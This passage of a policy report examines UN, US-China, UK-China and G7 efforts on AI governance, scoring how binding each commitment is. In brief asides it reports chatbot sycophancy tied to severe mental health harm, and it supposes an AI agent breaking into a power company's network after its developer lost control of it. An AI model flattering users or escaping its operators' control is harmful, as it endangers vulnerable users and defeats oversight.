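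The resolution's drafts excluded military uses in stages. The preamble of the second revision (UN, 2025) only placed the Compact in the "non-military domain". The next draft applied the limit explicitly to the resolution, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), extends it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. This leaves a gap, since a model that can break into a hospital's network can also break into an army's. The resolution does not explain how the UN would handle such dual-use technology, a question the British think tank Chatham House raised in *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025).

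The funding was dropped at the same time as the named secretariat. The Secretary-General must find staff within existing budgets, and the Assembly only encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute. Chatham House reported that the responsible UN office would apparently depend on voluntary funding, some of it from technology firms. That is a questionable way to fund independent advice about those firms, although donors must disclose their contributions publicly.

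The form of the political outcome was less settled. Negotiators tried a declaration, a chapter, a resolution and another declaration before agreeing on "common understandings". According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the proposal for a separate resolution had been contentious. UN (2025) contains that proposal, and a separate document, UN (2025), contains the negotiated declaration that replaced it three weeks later.

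On 17 July Chan Valverde (2025), the Costa Rican ambassador, and her Spanish colleague put the fourth revision, which they described as the final draft, under a silence procedure that ended at one o'clock the next afternoon. But the Assembly adopted a different text nearly six weeks later. "Negotiations" became "consultations", the declaration disappeared, and two provisions on the panel returned, one giving weight to governments' nominations and the other capping members from any one country at two. A government must have objected, but the public documents don't name it.

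*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the British digital-rights group Global Partners Digital, reported in June that the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, could not support the draft. The bloc wanted states in charge and more help for developing countries. Global Partners Digital itself called the second revision a "clear regression" because it reduced civil society's role, and wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes negotiated by states alone. The demands for state control and open participation conflicted, and a loose outcome was one of the few that both sides could tolerate.

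The negotiators strengthened some parts. Panel candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, which the second revision had only encouraged. The panel may update the Assembly twice a year instead of once. Negotiators also expanded the phrase "capacity gaps" in the June draft into a passage on access to AI, high-performance computing and skills, which looks like the G77's main gain. The group's spokesman later said it had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the UN's account of the meeting on 26 August.

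That meeting also shows that consensus is weak evidence of a government's views. The United States let the AI resolution pass by consensus, but the same morning it called a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

### A vote on forty names

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened the call for panel members when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025. More than 2,600 people applied. In his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates independently.

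When his list of forty reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the forty-member panel "as currently constituted" and to the project as a whole, calling both the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to return to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

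Ukraine abstained for a much narrower reason. Its representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about a Russian nominee, who he said helped to manage a large state-owned bank. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Britain made a useful request that the panel's members agree on how they will write reports, use evidence and settle disagreements, and then publish those procedures.

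The other 72 members recorded no vote. They weren't necessarily opposed, since delegations miss votes for many reasons. If the drafters had weakened the resolution partly to stop the United States from calling a vote, they had put one off for less than six months.

### The panel's first report

The members serve until February 2029. Their co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel had less than five months to prepare a report for Geneva, and the UN calls it preliminary.

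Tanner and colleagues summarise the UN scientific panel's findings, which cover seven areas from the science of AI to child safety. The length of software task that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The panel also documents links between severe mental health harm and sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

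On the divide between rich and poor countries, the panel argues that access to AI products is not enough, and that it matters more whether a country has the infrastructure, trained people and public institutions to influence how AI develops. This supports the G77's long-standing demand and makes it more precise than the 2024 resolutions did.

The panel also says that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Advising them on when to act without full evidence would be a natural next step, but the co-chairs declined to make any recommendations, arguing that doing so would politicise the panel's work. They had little choice under the resolution, and they may well be right that a panel giving advice would lose some governments' trust.

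The panel's independence is still in question, even though it stays out of policy. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three others state in the title of a Tech Policy Press article, listed by Tanner and colleagues, that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". The procedures Britain asked for would help, because outsiders could see how panel members with links to governments or companies handled disputed evidence.

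Before its next annual report, the panel plans to publish shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different instruments of AI governance work. The governance brief could be the most useful to other negotiators. Comparing what declarations, codes and laws have achieved would fall within the panel's mandate to synthesise research, and the findings could make governments quite uncomfortable without prescribing anything.

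### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Three weeks earlier, the UN (2026) had described it as a platform to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices" and advance inclusive discussions. Its two co-chairs hoped for more. Egriselda López of El Salvador spoke of tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. IT-Online quoted Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as saying the meeting should "spark AI's San Francisco moment", presumably a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN.

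Six months of consultations preceded the meeting and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Because governments negotiate UN texts on AI, their ranking helps explain why those texts give so much space to development.

The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights with human oversight. Delegations spoke on each theme from a list of speakers. A final plenary, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", covered how the many separate AI processes might fit together. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* scheduled ninety minutes for it.

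Attendance was high, though counts differ. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170. On either count, some of the 193 UN members did not attend. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that over sixty ministers came. The United States took part at a low level in a body it had called an overreach five months earlier. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

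In his opening speech, Guterres asked for much more than the agenda covered, though governments had no obligation to respond. He proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which the UN addresses in a separate process.

The only formal result was a chair's statement, the co-chairs' summary. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four "areas of emerging convergence":

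- AI holds great promise, provided that governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Unequal infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

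Probably no government would dispute the first three points, and even the United States could accept most of the fourth. The four points include no risk threshold, no duty to test models and no arrangement for reporting accidents. According to Tanner and colleagues, experts at a Brookings discussion two weeks later took a mostly positive view, and some thought that governments from poorer countries had had their first real chance to shape the subject. Others found the talks abstract. South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, asked for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress", neither of which the Geneva talks provided.

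### Two chief executives at the Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose legal obligations on every member, and unlike the panel and the Dialogue, it isn't limited to non-military AI. It held its first meeting on AI in July 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed it on 23 September 2026, and the Associated Press reported that they warned AI could be a risk to all.

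A briefing only informs the Council's fifteen members. To act on it, they would have to adopt a resolution, which takes nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members, or issue a presidential statement, which all fifteen must agree to. There is no clear evidence that either followed. The United States and China, where nearly all of the largest systems are, both hold vetoes, so either could block a binding Council rule on frontier AI.

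### Who should govern AI, in the words of each side

Supporters of working through the UN argue first that it represents all countries. Guterres said the panel would allow "all member states, regardless of their technological capacity, to engage on an equal footing". Uruguay's representative, speaking for the G77, asked for frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries". Spain's representative argued that AI makes countries depend on one another and therefore requires rules "that no State can build by itself".

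The Chinese government makes a similar argument and calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. In September 2026 its spokesperson said no country or company could develop effective solutions alone, Xinhua reported. China has asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". According to Chatham House, China worked with the G77 on the Compact to promote state-centred governance, strict sovereignty and non-interference. A UN process on those terms would give China many allies and little outside scrutiny of its own AI industry. China has also founded its own AI organisation outside the UN.

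The United States objects to giving international bodies authority over AI. A month after the consensus of August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Lovelace also warned in February against attempts to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

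The objection is wrong about what the UN has built, because the panel can't make recommendations and the Dialogue can't make decisions. It makes more sense as a fear of what might follow, since vague UN texts sometimes lead to firmer ones, and the 2025 drafts did include a declaration and a resolution on governance. It also reverses the American position of 2024, when the US ambassador celebrated the Assembly's choice to "govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us".

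Chatham House makes nearly the opposite complaint, calling the new mechanisms "mostly powerless" because they cannot enforce anything. It also warns that UN institutions "might not be able to keep pace with technological capabilities". Even the official who opened the panel's first briefing to the Assembly said the UN could be "bureaucratic and slow", according to an automatic transcript from the UN.

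The panel's own figures show roughly how far AI development can outpace the UN's work. Governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024, and its first report appeared about 21 months later. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, it doubled between three and five times while the UN chose the members and they wrote the report, growing between about eightfold and thirtyfold.

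The drafts also support the charge that consensus produces the lowest common denominator, since specific bodies and outcomes disappeared from them one after another. The Assembly doesn't have to work by consensus, and it could have passed the stronger text by vote in July 2025, probably by a wide margin. But a resolution passed over American objections would have lacked the country with three quarters of the largest systems' computing power, and any rule on frontier AI would lose most of its practical value without that country.

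Chatham House still concluded that "Imperfect international cooperation is better than no cooperation at all". This argument is strongest for countries that have no frontier developer and no seat in smaller groups. They get evidence from a panel they helped to appoint, and they are always invited to the Dialogue, but neither gives them any influence over how a company in California or Hangzhou trains its models.

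### What the UN texts commit anyone to

The scores, as before, are for obligation, precision and delegation. Scoring these texts is complicated because Assembly resolutions only make recommendations to governments, but the Assembly's decisions to set up bodies or instruct the Secretary-General bind the UN itself.

| Commitment | Score | Delivery | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
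| March 2024: members "encouraged" to develop rules for AI | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing to deliver | Does not arise |
| July 2024: call for a nondiscriminatory business environment | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing to deliver | Does not arise |
| Compact: governments will create a panel and start a dialogue | 1, 1, 0 | Done by July 2026 | No |
| August 2025: the panel presents a report at each annual Dialogue | 2, 2, 0 | Done in 2026, with a preliminary report | Partly; the International AI Safety Report covers similar ground |
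| August 2025: the UN holds the Dialogue in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 | 2, 2, 0 | First session done | No |
| August 2025: the Secretary-General provides "appropriate" support | 2, 0, 0 | Unclear | Does not arise |
| August 2025: the 2027 co-chairs consult governments on "common understandings" | 2, 1, 0 | Too early to tell | No |

Several of these are working commitments, and the UN has kept those that have fallen due, a better record than that of the Paris and New Delhi declarations. But every sentence that scored 2 requires UN officials, experts or co-chairs to hold a meeting or write a document, and no sentence requires a government to do anything about a frontier model.

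Delegation scores 0 throughout because the panel assesses AI, not whether governments keep their promises. The UN met its stated aim of holding a discussion, but Tammsaar's "San Francisco moment" did not come.

### What is left for New York

The second Dialogue is due on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They have the harder task, because the 2025 resolution requires them to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas".

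The resolution doesn't define "common understanding", which could mean a negotiated text of several pages or a list of headings like the one from Geneva. The first steps of the test will show whether it commits anyone to anything. The result then feeds into the review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

At that review the Assembly "may" also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but names venues only for 2026 and 2027, and participants in the Brookings discussion took this to mean it has a mandate for only one more session. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor can't abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) warns that it "could be deprioritized". The panel's members have been appointed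 into 2029, so they could still be writing annual reports after the Dialogue, which is meant to receive them, has ended.

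## Talks between two governments: the United States and China, and the United Kingdom and China

The United States and China can each block a binding UN rule on frontier AI, so any firm rule depends heavily on what the two governments can agree to. They first held official talks on AI in 2024, and the second session came more than two years later.

### From San Francisco to Lima

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to the talks when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. According to the American read-out, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments. They set no date, and the delegations met six months later.

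The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article on the history of the talks, the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and the state planning commission.

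According to Geopolitechs, Beijing treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, as it had once treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel on safety, misuse and security. This difference probably limited what the two sides could learn from each other, because diplomats can confirm that their government takes a risk seriously, but people closer to the laboratories are needed to explain how it is tested for.

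The delegations issued no joint statement. In separate read-outs, Washington called the discussion "candid and constructive" and Beijing called it "in-depth, professional and constructive", but each also included a complaint. The Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese had stated their "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression", mainly limits on the sale of advanced chips. CGTN reported only the Chinese complaint. The governments also disagreed about who should write the rules. China wanted the UN to be the main channel, while the United States spoke of "global consensus" without giving the UN a central role.

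Geopolitechs argues that for the two governments to discuss AI calmly at a time of such tension was already a meaningful step. That is a fair defence of a first meeting, but it became less convincing as months passed without a second.

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this point in their published accounts of the meeting. The Geneva talks had not produced a position that both governments published.

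The Lima statement concerns the decision to use a nuclear weapon and doesn't mention the systems that inform that decision. An AI system might interpret satellite data as showing incoming missiles and rank the possible responses, leaving a president a few minutes to choose. Because a human would still make the decision, both governments could say they had kept to the statement, even if the system had heavily influenced the outcome.

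### China's talks with Britain

China and the United Kingdom held a dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025, at a time when the American talks with China had stopped. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the co-chairs as Sun Xiaobo, head of the ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, head of the science and technology department at the British Foreign Office. Both brought officials from several other ministries, including the British department that houses the AI Security Institute.

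The two sides expressed support for "continued exchanges, mutual learning, and practical cooperation". They also agreed to keep communicating and coordinating on global AI governance, to advance the Global Digital Compact and to help developing countries build capacity. The read-out contains no date for another meeting and no named project.

The UK-China dialogue resembled the US-China talks in Geneva in its participants and its lack of a specific result. However, China's read-out records no dispute over chips, and the two governments could point to a UN text that both had already accepted. Britain had less to argue about with China than the United States did, but it could also offer less, because any UK-China agreement on frontier models would leave out the American companies that build most of them.

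### A new start through the trade talks

Many people expected Donald Trump's administration to revive the dialogue after he returned to office in January 2025. According to Geopolitechs, it remained lukewarm, and the two governments spent their time on chip exports and access to computing power instead.

The talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House announced on 17 May that he had "reached consensus with President Xi Jinping on several issues", which shows that American officials can also use "consensus" to mean individual points of agreement. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI, which the White House had not yet formally announced.

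American officials described its purpose differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He had in mind the sharp rise in ability he saw in Mythos, an Anthropic model. Trump was less definite. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing".

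Bessent's aim was more specific than anything the two governments had said in Geneva. It would be difficult to achieve because several leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. A protocol that kept the strongest models from non-state actors would have to change that practice or exempt it, and officials haven't said which they intend.

The next session took place within the trade negotiations, on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. UDN names the lead negotiators as Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's side of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called the session the "first dialogue on AI" under the trade mechanism. The two governments had already held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva, with a different ministry in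 charge.

Moving AI to the trade talks had advantages. Bessent and He Lifeng meet regularly and report to their presidents, so they can settle points that a department head would have to refer to a superior. Their teams also had a reason to keep meeting even if the AI discussions went badly. The main disadvantage is that AI safety now competes for attention with tariffs, farm purchases and investment, and either side could withhold cooperation on it to gain concessions elsewhere. It is also unclear how many of the participants could discuss how to test a frontier model.

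### The September texts, line by line

Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. At the White House with Trump on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes both men.

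The White House published its fact sheet late on 25 September, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces its sentences on AI. China published a list of eight outcomes the next day, with AI as the seventh. The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) give the list in the same wording.

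| Subject | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
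| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

The sentences match so closely that the two teams must have drafted them together, or at least exchanged drafts. This makes them stronger evidence of an agreement than the Geneva read-outs, in which each government described the meeting in its own way. The remaining differences are small, but three could matter later.

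Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and his administration applies the term to AI in general. If both governments read it that way, the two names mean the same thing. But researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability in nearly every field, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the system involved was not superintelligent. The Chinese term, "AI incidents", is broader and could include a collision between two driverless taxis. Neither text limits the channel to frontier models or to serious events.

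The dates differ by one word. Strictly, "by November" means by 31 October, but most people would accept a meeting during November. It is less clear what would count as an "exchange". The Korea Times said the phrase apparently referred to the meeting between Trump and Xi due in Shenzhen that month, while UDN later reported a separate session of the dialogue. If that session did not take place, either government could say that the presidents had kept the promise by discussing AI in Shenzhen.

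The United States described the dialogue as already existing, while China said the two sides had agreed to create it. The American wording fits the facts better, because Bessent's and He's teams had just held a session. In these texts, neither government said who leads the dialogue, how often it meets or what it should produce.

The sentence on incidents is even less specific. The two governments agreed that a channel should exist, but Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other.

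China's list ends with a promise that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This promise is a useful comparison because officials followed it up in public. A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, and the Pentagon issued a statement on the meeting. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement, but outsiders could see that work had begun within six weeks.

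### An unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the AI dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command. He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on the speech from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the two governments were still establishing the incident channel.

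The dialogue had done little to change the wider contest by the time the presidents met. On 16 November, days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The same day, a reporter in Beijing asked whether a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the summit. Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokesperson, objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", as China News Service reported in Chinese, but she did not threaten the meeting and said the two sides were staying in touch about it.

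Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent ranked the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

Bessent described the understanding in three ways during the interview. He began with "any military decisions", then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and ended with "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version is the broadest and would cover a drone choosing a target or a program rerouting fuel trucks. The last is the narrowest and would allow a general to approve an invasion and leave every later decision to machines, so any government would probably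 find it easy to accept.

In Xinhua's account, which Rediff (2026) sets beside Bessent's, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Those words express Xi's wish, whereas Bessent described an agreement between the two presidents. They also don't mention the military. They resemble what Xi had said at the White House in September, so they may record a standing Chinese position more than a new understanding.

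VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. This makes it weaker than the Lima agreement, where both governments published the same point. It would be much broader than Lima if it held, because it covers conventional weapons, but the two governments have no common wording that anyone could check it against.

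Both armed forces have reasons to test the limits of the understanding. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an article for The Epoch Times, notes that in September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He thought commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone had defined which decisions must stay with people. If he is right, listing those decisions would strengthen the understanding more than affirming the principle again.

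Trump went further than Bessent when he told reporters on 20 November, according to Frudd, that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he named no guardrail or regulation. He said he would oppose rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

In Shenzhen on 19 November, after their bilateral meeting, Trump and Xi joined President Vladimir Putin for the first summit of the three countries' leaders, and the three issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists the declaration's subjects as UN reform, energy security, the International Criminal Court and the reduction of nuclear risks, with no point on AI. Only Putin raised AI governance, in his own remarks. The declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, so it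 was an obvious place to repeat the Lima sentence and add Russia to it, but nothing in Xinhua's account suggests that the leaders did so.

### The exchange due in November

UDN reported that the United States and China had confirmed the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November. Bessent had said on 10 November that preparations were under way, and the teams had discussed the agenda, participants and topics, partly in person and partly online.

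News searches on 4 December 2026 found no report that the session took place, so it is best described as unconfirmed until one of the governments says more. The searches weren't exhaustive, and the governments may have met without announcing it, postponed the session or published a short notice that few outlets picked up. But a week without news is a little surprising, because China's commerce ministry had announced the September session within days and the Pentagon had publicised the military working group.

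### Why these talks could matter more than any others

Wu Xinbo, who heads the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued for bilateral talks shortly before the Washington summit. In remarks reported by World Journal, he estimated that the two countries have 90% of the world's AI capability, and he thought they should consider a set of AI rules. Their shares of the largest AI supercomputers also add up to about 90% in the UN panel's figures. On those numbers, a rule that both countries followed would cover nearly every frontier model, even if no other government signed it.

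Competition gives the United States and China another reason to talk. American officials and companies point to China when they resist limits, as Trump did in his interview in May. Neither government can remove that excuse alone, because any limit it adopts might give its rival the lead. If both accepted the same limit, and each could see the other keeping it, neither would have to choose between safety and its position in the race. But the rivalry also makes each side reluctant to be inspected, and the September texts contain nothing about inspection.

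Talks to prevent misunderstanding require much less trust. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a power company's network. The victim's government may not know whether a foreign state ordered the attack, a criminal did, or a company lost control of its own system. Bessent told his New York audience that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Each government gains from avoiding retaliation against the wrong target, even if it distrusts the other completely. This is the most convincing reason for the talks, and it may explain why the incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on.

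Other countries have reason to be uneasy about rules that two powers write for themselves, because the dangers also affect states that took no part in the negotiation. The two governments might also agree on terms that protect their own companies, for instance by restricting access to models that poorer countries want to use. China's position is awkward because it calls the UN the main channel while negotiating separately with Washington. These approaches can be compatible if the UN later takes up what the two powers have agreed, but so far they have agreed on very little.

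Bilateral talks also depend on the state of the relationship. UA.News reports that Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they used it little. An AI dialogue inside the trade talks could stop just as suddenly in a dispute over chips or tariffs, and a misread incident would do the most damage when relations are at their worst.

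### What each side suspects

Wu also voiced the main Chinese suspicion. He said that the United States had tried everything to slow China's progress in AI and that its proposal for a dialogue was another way to delay it, so China "must be very careful". Leaders of American technology companies had just called for slower development, which encouraged this view. If both countries slowed down, the one in the lead would stay ahead, and American officials repeatedly say that is the United States.

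The outcome gives his suspicion little support so far. The September texts contain no request to slow down, limit a training run or hold back a model. Wu saw no sign that the United States intended to slow its own development, and Trump had said he wanted to leave AI where it was. The American measures that do slow China are the chip controls, which Washington tightened outside the dialogue. His warning would be more relevant if the talks moved on to shared limits.

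American suspicion is partly about the technology itself. Bessent said the attacks using AI came from Chinese models, which he called dangerous, and that America's best defence was for its own laboratories to stay at the frontier. He gave no figures to support this in the interview. He saw no conflict between this position and the understanding on military decisions, because he thought a promise to keep humans involved has "nothing to do with competition".

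An American negotiator might also understandably worry that China wants the talks as a way to get chips. Chinese officials raised the export controls in Geneva, and the vice-premier who leads the AI dialogue also leads the trade negotiations. Events since September are somewhat reassuring. China went ahead with the Shenzhen summit even though the Commerce Department had tightened its rules three days earlier. Bessent said Chinese companies were placing few orders even for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence. China may therefore have less to ask for than Washington fears, or it may be waiting for a better time to ask.

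Exchanging methods for testing models carries a more technical risk. A test for whether a model can help to design a pathogen contains hints about what such help would look like, and its results show where safeguards fail. The two sides can reduce this risk by sharing how they organise their tests, such as when they run them and who reviews the results, and withholding the dangerous questions. Even this modest exchange would give each side more than the Geneva read-outs record.

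Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, doubts that technical cooperation can get far without agreement at the "philosophical level". At the same forum as Wu, he cited Xi's principle that AI should put people first and serve good ends. But technical cooperation seems the better first step. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 despite deep disagreements, and an incident channel can work without a shared philosophy. David Finkelstein, a China specialist at the American research organisation CNA, made a more practical proposal at the forum. He said the two armed forces had to discuss how AI enters military command, especially nuclear command. His call for talks suggests that the Lima sentence had not settled the matter.

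### The test applied to Lima and Washington

The United States had stated the aim behind the Lima sentence in May 2024, when Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to match American, British and French declarations that humans would always make decisions on using nuclear weapons. Lima achieved half of that aim, because only China joined.

Bessent and Trump had conflicting aims for the September summit. It didn't produce the protocol against non-state actors that Bessent wanted, but it came very close to leaving AI where it was, as Trump wished. The scores below are for obligation, precision and delegation, with the British dialogue included for comparison.

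| Wording | Score | Delivery | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima: the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | 0, 1, 0 | Unknown; outsiders can't see inside nuclear command systems | Yes for the United States; probably for China |
| UK and China: maintain communication and coordination | 1, 0, 0 | Nobody could say | Does not arise |
| Washington: a dialogue to exchange views on AI | 1, 1, 0 | Partly done; one session, held before the text came out | Probably; the presidents had agreed to it in May |
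| Washington: the next exchange by, or in, November | 1, 1, 0 | Unconfirmed on 4 December 2026 | Unclear |
| Washington: a channel for AI incidents | 1, 1, 0 | Not finished on 10 November | Unlikely |

The score for Lima may look harsh, since it rests on the second step of the test, which treats "affirmed the need" for human control as expressing a view. Arguably, a president who affirms a need concerning weapons that only he can order into use is in effect making a promise. Raising the obligation score to 1 would make the sentence a working commitment, but it would hardly change the evidence on delivery. The United States had adopted the policy in 2022, before the meeting, and China's leaders have never shown any wish to hand such a decision to a subordinate or a machine. Lima is useful mainly for its wording, which later negotiators can reuse because both governments have already accepted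 it.

All three promises from Washington qualify as working commitments, but only barely. The November exchange scores 1 for precision, even though it has a date, because the texts don't specify who must meet. The 2015 cyber agreement scored 2 for a similar promise because it named the ministries and the American co-chairs. Adding "led by the treasury secretary and the vice-premier" would have stopped anyone from counting the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange.

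The incident channel has no deadline, but a reasonable date for a first check is December 2026, when Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. By then each government should at least be able to name the office that would take the other's call.

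## Agreements among smaller groups: the G7, the Council of Europe and rival US and Chinese partnerships

The talks between Washington and Beijing suggest that limiting negotiations to a few participants, or even two, is not enough to produce a firm text. Governments with similar political systems or interests might do better because they have less to argue about. Four smaller groups have tried. The G7 wrote a code for AI developers, and the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU) wrote a treaty. The United States and China each brought together their own partners in the summer of 2026.

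### The G7's code and the companies' reports

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and by October had produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions for them to take, such as testing for risks before and after releasing a system, publishing its limitations, sharing information about incidents and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The governments committed to very little themselves, and none of them is required to make companies follow the code.

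Unusually for AI diplomacy, the G7 asked an outside body to follow up on its code. It asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, for ways to "monitor the voluntary application" of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a pilot in mid-2024, the OECD opened its reporting framework on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

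Participating companies fill in a questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure information and authenticate content. The OECD publishes the answers in full and encourages companies to update them every year. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being listed by the OECD is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

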